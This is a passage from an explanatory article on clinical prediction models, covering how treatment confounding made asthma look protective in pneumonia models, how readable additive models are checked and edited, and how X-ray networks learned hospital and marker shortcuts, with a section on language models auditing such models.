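A model can also prevent doctors from gathering the evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital might not notice, because none of them would receive it.

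Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same trial in 1997. They would have counted the pneumonia model as useful if more patients stayed at home and patients overall did at least as well.

### Would a better question have been enough?

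If the real fault was that the models predicted the wrong thing, the researchers might have avoided it by defining the problem properly, without inspecting any model. They had seen the difficulty by 1995, when Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that any model based on these records assumes that patients with a low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one at home. The 1997 paper repeats the assumption and explains that ideal data will probably never exist, because researchers would have to send pneumonia patients home or to hospital at random, and some of those sent home would be severely ill.

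Thinking about the problem this way casts doubt on every group whose good results might depend on hospital care, including pregnant women and people with chest pain, while reading the rules exposed only the problem with asthma. But this reasoning did not tell the researchers whether the assumption was false, or for whom.

Better data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The second dataset included patients treated at home. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues used it to estimate what would happen if hospitals followed the neural network's recommendations. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network seemed at least as safe as the doctors' decisions, and the researchers estimated that following it could save nearly $1.5 billion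 a year in the United States.

However, 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed that they would have done just as well, and stressed that their results were preliminary. The assumption had some support from a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. But that was an average result, and a small group such as asthmatics could still have been harmed.

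The choice of target may also have helped. The second dataset recorded a dire outcome for an asthmatic who went straight to intensive care with respiratory failure, even if the patient recovered. A model trained on that target would be less likely to learn that asthma is protective, although the change made no difference for patients whom doctors admitted to intensive care only as a precaution.

The team might have found the pattern without a readable model, from a table of death rates for each illness, if somebody had thought to check asthma. The rule helped because it gave the doctors a specific claim about a specific group, and they knew enough about asthma to see what was wrong with it. Methods for predicting outcomes under intervention need the same kind of knowledge, because somebody has to judge which factors influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

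People can also misread a pattern they can see. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British model of deaths from covid-19, based on the records of more than 17 million adults. In the model, current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. A likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, and so counted some of the harm from smoking under those diseases. The researchers who built the model warned against interpreting its results as causal, but policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking protected people, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield the vulnerable.

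## How does a readable model show a dangerous rule, and how is it repaired?

The Pittsburgh researchers found the asthma rule in a readable model but could not check their neural network for it. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger set of pneumonia records with a model that people can read as a series of graphs. Caruana later said it was as accurate as the best of the old networks. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but this time the researchers could see and change the pattern in the accurate model itself.

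### How the graphs add up to a probability

The model is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It gives each patient a score for every feature, adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the patient's value for one feature, such as an age of 86, and f₁ is a curve that gives a score for each age. f₁₂ gives a score for a combination of two features, and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everybody. The scores are in log odds, so a positive score raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it.

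Logistic regression has the same form, except that every curve must be a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. A GA2M learns the shape of the curve from the data. In the pneumonia model, the score for age is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, climbs quickly until 90 and then levels off. In the 1990s, doctors avoided the straight-line restriction by dividing age into ten bands. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the doctors' bands for age and other measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so the learned shapes account for some of the GA2M's accuracy.

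The training algorithm builds each curve out of many very small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature to correct part of the error left by the earlier trees, and the finished curve is a series of flat steps. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. Where the curves differed widely, the graph has wide error bars, and a bump there is weak evidence of a real pattern.

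Once the single-feature curves are finished, the algorithm looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, and the model uses 10 of them. Each pair is shown as a heat map, a grid in which colour stands for the score. The heat map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest adults, while among patients without cancer the risk rises with age. The whole model consists of 46 graphs and 10 heat maps.

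The program also centres each graph by shifting it up or down until its average score across the training patients is zero. A score of zero therefore means average risk rather than no risk. Centring lets an editor delete a graph without pushing everybody's predictions up or down.

The last step converts the total into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A total of 0 means a 50% risk, −1 means 26.9%, −2 means 11.9% and −3 means 4.7%. Many people now use a version of the GA2M called the explainable boosting machine, which is part of the free software package InterpretML.

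### What the pneumonia graphs revealed

On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that averages many large decision trees. These gaps are small, and the result matters mainly because the researchers lost no accuracy on these data by using a model they could read.

Caruana and colleagues suspected but did not confirm that the low scores for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had the same cause as the low score for asthma. They recommended investigating both and removing or editing the graphs if the suspicion proved right.

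The graph for heart rate showed a different problem. The model predicted high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120 beats a minute. The researchers found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The database had a zero for 91% of patients, because it used zero for any heart rate that staff had not measured or had assumed was normal. If a hospital connected this model to a monitor, most readings would fall in a range where the model had no data. A held-out test could not reveal this, because the held-out records used zeros in the same way.

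The jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and the drop after 100, remained puzzling. The researchers suggested that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the drop after 100 was probably overfitting, because few patients were that old. They warned against reading any of the graphs as causal. Adding or removing one feature and retraining the model would change the graphs of other features correlated with it.

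Reading every graph becomes impractical when a model is large. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M on 195,901 patients and 3,956 features to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.783, about the same as the best opaque model they tried, but it had more than 4,000 graphs. The researchers therefore examined three patients and listed the six graphs that added most to each patient's predicted risk. One patient, with a 93% predicted chance of returning, had already been an inpatient 40 times.

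Such lists help a doctor understand why a patient has a high score. They are less useful for finding an error like the one about asthma, which lowers the score and so would appear at the other end of the list. The patients it endangers also have low predicted risks, so a doctor has less reason to look at their lists.

### Repairing the asthma score

A worked example shows how much one score can matter. In the pneumonia records, 10.86% of patients died, so the log odds of death were ln(0.1086/0.8914), or −2.105. The patient in the example is 86, which adds 0.35 to the log odds in the 2015 model. Every other score except the one for asthma is assumed to be zero, and the asthma scores below are invented.

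| Asthma score | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, as learned from the records | −1.955 | 12.4% |
| 0, after deleting the graph | −1.755 | 14.7% |
| +0.3, after an expert redraws it | −1.455 | 18.9% |

If the hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 14%, this patient would go home under the original model and stay under either repair. The edit changes nothing else in the formula, so the developer knows exactly which patients it affects and by how much. Retraining the old neural network without the asthma feature might have changed thousands of other predictions in ways nobody could interpret.

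Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, carried out this repair with GAM Changer, a tool for editing such graphs. Users select part of a curve and drag, flatten or smooth it. The tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects, and it keeps a log in which users can explain and undo each change. After talking with a doctor on the team, the researchers set the asthma score to zero. They called this a conservative edit, because asthmatics may really be at higher risk than other patients.

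They also raised the scores of patients over 100 to match those of slightly younger people. The doctors feared that the model would otherwise deprive very old patients of care. On a sample of 5,000 patients, accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the edited model wrongly predicted that two patients who had survived would die.

A repair like this will often lower the test score, as in the swimming pool example, but the drop may be tiny. With the invented death rates from the Pittsburgh example, and one patient in ten with asthma, a model that used only asthma and rated it as protective would have an AUC of 0.508. Deleting the asthma score would lower the AUC to 0.5, and rating asthma as dangerous would lower it to 0.492. A developer comparing AUCs might not notice the difference. A lower score doesn't prove that an edit has made the model safer, since a bad edit would lower it too, so developers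 have to justify the edit using what doctors know about asthma.

### Checking the whole model

Caruana (2017) asked an audience to imagine a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said that an expert must be able to understand and edit the model before anyone uses it on patients.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe one complete check in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They trained an explainable boosting machine on 15,589 intensive care stays at University Hospital Münster to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior doctors and the model's developer agreed beforehand on four reasons for objecting to a graph in the model: it reproduced an unfair disparity in care, it reflected a quirk of the hospital's data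 collection, it contradicted medical knowledge, or nobody could tell what it meant.

They read 85 graphs in four hours. They found problems in 33 and removed 18, including all five heat maps, which combined features that doctors do not usually consider together. The model's AUC was 0.646 before the check and 0.680 after it, with most of the difference coming from the removal of the heat maps. An opaque boosted-tree model with all 1,423 features scored 0.665. The scores varied enough between time periods that none of these differences is reliable, but the check did not visibly reduce the model's performance.

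Five of the removed graphs concerned a blood-clotting test. The doctors noticed that the hospital had changed its procedure for the test in 2019, so patterns from earlier years no longer applied. Nobody had raised this before the meeting.

The check also had weaknesses. Most graphs looked odd somewhere, and the team had no firm rule for when to remove one, so Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different ones. The team also tended to invent explanations for surprising curves without clear evidence, and to trust the algorithm more when a graph was hard to understand. An automatic procedure had already reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80, and may have dropped some that would have revealed confounding. Checking the larger readmission model from 2015 at three minutes a graph would take more than 200 hours.

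These experiences suggest the following procedure:

1. Before seeing any graph, write down the expected direction for each feature, such as "asthma: higher risk". This makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards.
2. Compare each graph with the expectation, paying most attention to parts that affect many patients or could deny somebody care.
3. Trace each conflict to its cause by looking at the raw data and asking people who know how the hospital treats and records such patients.
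4. Decide whether to keep the graph, edit it, constrain its direction, retrain the model on better data or abandon the model.

Step 3 matters because conflicts that look alike can have very different causes. The examples below come from the three teams' models, and most of the causes given are the teams' best guesses.

| Surprising pattern | Probable cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of dying | Early, intensive treatment | Edit, or retrain with data on treatment |
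| Heart rates from 40 to 120 make no difference | The database recorded them as zero | Retrain with real measurements |
| Some slow clotting times lower the risk of readmission | An old measurement procedure | Remove |
| Risk of dying falls after age 100 | Very few patients, or unusually hardy ones | Flatten the curve |
| Sepsis risk is lowest when breathing is slower than "normal" | The official normal range is too high | Keep |
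| Very frequent outpatient visits lower the risk of readmission | Dialysis patients already see doctors every week | Keep, if the aim is only to predict readmission |

The breathing example comes from a model of sepsis in children that Wang and colleagues also edited. The model predicted the lowest risk at about five breaths a minute below the supposed normal rate. The researchers kept this part of the curve because healthy adults breathe 12 to 15 times a minute, although the textbook range goes up to 20. The model was right in this case, so automatically correcting every conflict with expectations would have introduced an error.

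A conflict can even reveal something useful. The asthma pattern suggests that prompt, intensive treatment saves lives, and doctors might ask which other patients would benefit from it. But most surprises are probably noise. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) collected 601 unexpected relationships that a language model had found in eight models of stroke outcomes. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the same trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

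Testing a surprising pattern on later patients is a good way to screen out noise, but a confounded pattern, such as the one for asthma, can hold in those patients too.

Retraining makes sense when better data exist, for instance when a hospital starts to record real heart rates. Abandoning the model may be the only safe choice when a decision depends on a number nobody knows, such as an asthmatic's risk at home. It may also be the only safe choice when reviewers find so many faults that they no longer trust the graphs they have already approved.

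### Why editing one graph may not be enough

When two features carry nearly the same information, an additive model can divide the effect between them. In *Monotone models*, a public discussion with InterpretML's developers, a user called Garve demonstrated this by copying one column of a dataset and training a model on all the columns. The model split the importance equally between the original and the copy.

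If the pneumonia records listed both asthma and inhaler prescriptions, for the same people, the model might give each a score of −0.1 instead of giving one of them −0.2. An editor who set the asthma score to zero would then raise the 86-year-old's risk from 12.4% to only 13.5%, and the patient would still go home under the 14% rule. The real records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which only partly overlap with asthma. Wang and colleagues describe repairs to the age and asthma scores, but not to the scores for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues had also suspected. GAM Changer helps with the problem of overlapping features by listing those on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else.

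Heat maps can also hide part of a feature's effect. If the model had a heat map for asthma and age, deleting the asthma graph would leave that heat map in place. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, the reference guide to one version of the software, therefore lists separate commands for deleting a single graph and for deleting a feature and every graph that uses it.

Another option is a monotonic constraint, which forces a curve to go only up or only down. InterpretML can impose one after training with isotonic regression, which makes the smallest change that removes any movement in the wrong direction. For example, if the curve may only rise and four equally large age groups have scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, it replaces the middle two with their average, giving 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. Wang and colleagues used this method on the children's breathing rates because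 a straight line would have erased a real plateau, where children with milder lung conditions such as bronchiolitis tend to be. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, requiring that the score not fall would set both values to their average, which is zero. The constraint can therefore remove the false protective effect of asthma, but it cannot add the risk that the model is missing.

Developers can also impose the constraint during training, but correlated features then cause more trouble. If the program is not allowed to give asthma a negative score, it can give the whole −0.2 to the inhaler. The asthma graph would look harmless while every asthmatic's prediction stayed the same. In the discussion that Garve started, Caruana pointed out that this happens with every learning method, and that a readable model at least makes it easier to see. InterpretML's developers recommend editing after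 training in almost all cases, except where the relationship is certain, as in some physical systems.

Several users disagreed. Garve argued that a later edit changes only the model's output, but the model has still learned the wrong thing. Another user, who works in a regulated industry, needs constraints on every feature because lenders there must give sensible reasons for refusing a loan. A lender with a U-shaped curve for debt might have to explain that its model penalises people for owing too little as well as too much. Caruana agreed that constraints during training work best when they apply to every feature, since the program then cannot shift the unwanted pattern to an unconstrained one.

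None of these methods determines the correct score. In the earlier invented example, the weight for asthma without intensive care was about +0.70, but real records do not contain that number, and the +0.3 in the repair above was a choice. Such choices varied when Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still raised the scores, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another refused to raise them without consulting a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone with access to a model could add any relationship they wanted.

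Whether to prefer false alarms or missed cases also depends on the disease. The doctor who edited the sepsis model preferred false alarms and raised scores wherever the data were doubtful. Wang and colleagues note that they would do the opposite for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Editing a graph also cannot correct what a model was trained to predict. The sepsis model predicted whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, which is a proxy for having it, so any child whose sepsis doctors had missed counted as healthy.

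### Can a language model read the graphs?

If reading 85 graphs takes a team four hours, a program that flags the suspicious ones would help. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) tried using GPT-4 for this in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. They converted each graph of a pneumonia model into a list of numbers, gave GPT-4 one list at a time and asked it to point out anything abnormal. GPT-4 then ranked the surprising findings across the whole model.

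It found several patterns worth checking, such as a falling risk of death at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney failure. It suggested that these patients were either too few for a reliable estimate or receiving more aggressive care, the kind of explanation doctors had given for asthma. But its final list of six features left out asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. It mentioned a drop in risk at extremely fast heart rates but not the empty range from 40 to 120. It also described the fall in risk as blood pressure rose as surprising, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in severe infections.

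GPT-4 made a more basic mistake when the researchers asked about the risk of an 82-year-old. It converted the age score of 0.29 directly into a probability and answered 57.2%, which the paper accepts as correct. That calculation leaves out the baseline of −2.105, and including it gives a risk of about 14%. The weaker GPT-3.5 described five surprising patterns in a pneumonia model without having been shown the model.

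In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 could read such graphs. It read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. To check that it was not just repeating its training data, they swapped the scores for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 described the altered graph correctly and called it counterintuitive.

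Newer systems are much better at finding faults. Liu and Yang took eight models of stroke outcomes, including two explainable boosting machines, and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk of a particular group, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and some had a sudden step in risk for no medical reason. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no access to the graphs or formulas and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, but it found the fault in 69 of 72 attempts and almost always listed it first. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for.

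It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real but tiny steps in the curves, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. The explainable boosting machines, whose curves consist of steps, averaged 22.5 reports per attempt. A doctor would still have to sort through the reports, though a program could first discard those that don't match the model's predictions.

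All three failures involved the same fault, in which the altered model treated a symptom of stroke as slightly protective. This was the smallest of the reversed risk factors and the closest in size to the invented asthma score. A much simpler program found all 24 faults. Liu and Yang wrote that program knowing what kinds of fault to expect, and gave it a list of ten risk factors that should all make the outcome worse.

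## Why do hospital models predict from the wrong clues?

Data scientists could repair the pneumonia model because asthma had its own graph. Networks that read X-rays are harder to check, because a typical one takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers, and no single number means anything to a doctor. Such networks have learned to recognise hospitals, scanners and labels when their developers wanted them to recognise disease. Models that read patient records can similarly learn from a doctor's orders, and then warn about an illness the doctor already suspects.

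### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays still works at a hospital whose X-rays were not used to train it. They collected 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. No patient from NIH or Mount Sinai appeared in both the training and the test set, and the researchers used the Indiana X-rays only for external testing.

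A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower on each training hospital alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

The reason is that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays had the label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Given a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would order them correctly about 73% of the time and tie them about 25% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test set and got 0.861. Networks trained on a single hospital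 scored lower on held-out X-rays from that hospital (0.750 at NIH and 0.802 at Mount Sinai).

The combined network still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, but the comparison is rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The danger was that a hospital would trust the figure of 0.931. With the threshold set for a screening test, the network caught 38 of Indiana's 39 cases but also flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of its flags were correct.

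### Could the network really recognise the hospital?

The researchers trained another network to see whether it could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

A hospital can't avoid the problem simply by training a model on its own patients. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the department would also help a model predict the disease. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive held the emergency X-rays in inverted colours, with air showing as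 white.

This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so Zech and colleagues tested that with an experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in each set. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
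|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of these five networks, the one with the worst score on the held-out test did best in Indiana. A developer who chose by held-out score would have picked the network that did worst elsewhere.

This experiment is better evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the hospitals differed in other ways. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, while most at Mount Sinai were inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also labelled an X-ray as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Those differences could lower a network's score in Indiana, but they were the same in every row of the table, so they don't explain why the score fell as the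 hospital became a better clue to pneumonia.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that colours each part of an image according to how much that part contributed to the model's output.

Zech and colleagues made a coarse kind of map from the last image layer of the network that named hospitals. This layer divides the X-ray into a grid of 7 by 7 squares and measures how strongly each square matches many learned patterns. To score a square for NIH, the method multiplies each measurement by the weight that the network gives that pattern as evidence for NIH, then adds up the results:

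score(square) = b₀ + b₁ × pattern₁ + b₂ × pattern₂ + …

It does the same for the other two hospitals and converts the three scores into probabilities. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners gave especially strong evidence. Technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without the token, because most of the other squares also revealed it, perhaps through differences in how each hospital processed or compressed its images.

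These maps describe the network that identified hospitals. They show that the token reveals where an X-ray came from, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it. An outside test exposed the fault, and the experiment with pneumonia rates identified its cause. The maps suggested one way a network could identify the hospital.

A finer method, called Expected Gradients, gives a value to every pixel. It compares the X-ray with other images and measures how the model's output changes on the way from one to the other. For pixel i of image x, the value is the average of

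(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over many comparison images x′ and many values of α between 0 and 1. Here f is the model's output, and x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two images: α = 0 gives the comparison image, α = 1 gives the X-ray, and 0.5 gives an equal mixture. The first factor is how much the pixel differs between the images. The second is the slope, meaning how much the output changes when the pixel becomes slightly brighter.

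An invented two-pixel model with the output 2 × lung + 6 × marker shows the arithmetic. The lung and marker pixels have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0 in the comparison image, and 0.7 and 1 in the patient's X-ray. The method credits the lung pixel with 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the marker pixel with 1 × 6 = 6, which add up to the difference between the two outputs, 7.4 and 0.4. In a real network the slope changes as the picture changes, so the method must average it over many blends of the two images.

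A map of this kind shows which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may have detected disease or responded to the contrast of a particular scanner. Researchers also disagree about how reliable such maps are.

### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels

In 2020 scientists built thousands of models to identify COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many reported excellent results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt and audited models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

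The usual training data was badly flawed because its positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and pictures from websites, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from NIH. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the answer perfectly. The researchers also assembled a second dataset, which they expected to be safer, with both kinds of image from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

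Models trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on its held-out images but 0.76 on the Valencia images, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Models trained on the Valencia images lost more, falling from 0.995 on that dataset to 0.70 on the first. The Valencia data were less reliable than they had seemed, because the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

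DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that the network was so complex that it could learn any quirk, but the performance of a simpler network and a logistic regression fell just as much. The second was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets, since images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

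Saliency maps then suggested what the models were using. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources, and the arrows that authors had drawn on their published figures. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. These features probably reflected how staff had positioned the patient, and radiologists do not routinely use them to assess COVID-19.

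The researchers also used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to look for differences between the two groups of images. One part of a GAN redraws negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, while another is trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A second pair of networks redraws positive X-rays as negative ones. To discourage needless changes, the networks are also trained so that an image redrawn in one direction and then back matches the original. The GAN altered the lungs in a way consistent with COVID-19, so the images did contain real signs of disease that a model could learn. But it also often added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image. The detectors reliably gave the opposite diagnosis when tested on the redrawn images.

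A GAN can show how the training images differ, but a detector need not use every difference. The most direct evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. In one test, the researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The negative patient's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. The positive patient's fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative patient's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's score by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700, even though the lungs were unchanged.

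The outside test showed that something was wrong, the maps suggested what it was, and the edits confirmed that the models responded to it. The maps and edits also helped expose a problem that an outside test would miss. The difference in patients' positions appeared in both datasets, so a model that used it would keep some of its undeserved accuracy in the new hospital. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the machine had taken the X-ray, about as well in one dataset as in the other. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use that too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they inferred this from several pieces of evidence and didn't measure it directly.

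It is unclear whether any patient was harmed. The University of Washington's Allen School, where the three researchers worked, reported in 2021 that clinical use of such models was thought to be rare or nonexistent. Hospitals had deployed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear what they used it for.

### Can developers remove a shortcut?

Janizek told Physics World that changing the type of network had little effect, while collecting better data had a large one. The simplest precaution is for every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative images, so that a model can't predict the diagnosis just by recognising the hospital.

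If the data already exist, developers can try to train a network to ignore a particular clue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction of the X-ray. Staff usually take front-to-back X-rays of patients who are too ill to stand, so the direction is a clue to how ill somebody is. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the clue from what the first has learned, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. The pneumonia model trained this way did better on another hospital's X-rays than an ordinary model or one that used earlier methods. The method only works for a clue that somebody has thought of and recorded. It also fails when the source of an X-ray always matches the diagnosis, as in the first COVID-19 dataset, because a network that ignored the source would have to ignore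 the diagnosis too.

Researchers have also looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, trained "detective" networks that could each use only one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC well away from 0.5, that property is a possible shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the properties the detectives were built to test, so checking for the marker tokens would require a separate detective.

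Pretraining might also help. Developers often take a network already trained on a very large collection of images and adapt it to a smaller medical dataset. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, but their networks still learned shortcuts. Sophie Crawford Haynes and co-authors compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on other chest X-rays. The COVID-19 models pretrained on chest X-rays lost significantly less accuracy on new datasets. They also depended less on areas outside the lungs, according to an occlusion test, which covers part of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. The type of images used in pretraining therefore matters as well as the number, but even the models pretrained on chest X-rays lost some accuracy on new datasets.

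*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from March 2025, identifies shortcuts as a major reason why so few of the COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. It notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that more data does not necessarily help. The paper introduces AutoQC, a free program that checks and standardises large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to review. A tool like this might have helped two researchers spot Mount Sinai's inverted images sooner, but somebody would still have to decide whether an oddity was related to the disease.

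### A chest tube as a clue

Some misleading clues would remain even with better data from more hospitals, because doctors everywhere create them. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and collapses a lung, by draining the air through a chest tube. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes frequently appear in NIH's X-rays of patients with pneumothorax. A network could learn to detect the easily visible tube instead of the collapsed lung, which can be subtle.

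Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those patients already have a chest tube as treatment. Of the 900 other patients, 9 have a chest tube for another reason. A model that detected only the tubes would have a recall of 80%, a precision of 90% and an AUC of about 0.9. In an emergency department, where nobody has been treated yet, it would miss every case. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal this problem if that hospital's records also came mostly from treated patients.

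This is related to the confounding by treatment that made asthma look harmless, but here the treatment makes the model look accurate by revealing the diagnosis. The model would be finding patients whom a doctor had already identified. If a saliency map highlighted the tube, a radiologist would be suspicious at once, because radiologists know what the tube is for. The same kind of clue can be harder to notice in a patient's electronic record, where it can be a line of text saying that somebody ordered a test.

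### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes.

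The first version was a logistic regression, so people could probably have read it if Epic had published it. But Epic kept it secret, so outsiders could study it only by comparing its scores with what happened to patients.

In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic had reported, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). It nevertheless raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, or roughly 6,900 stays. Only 843 of those stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

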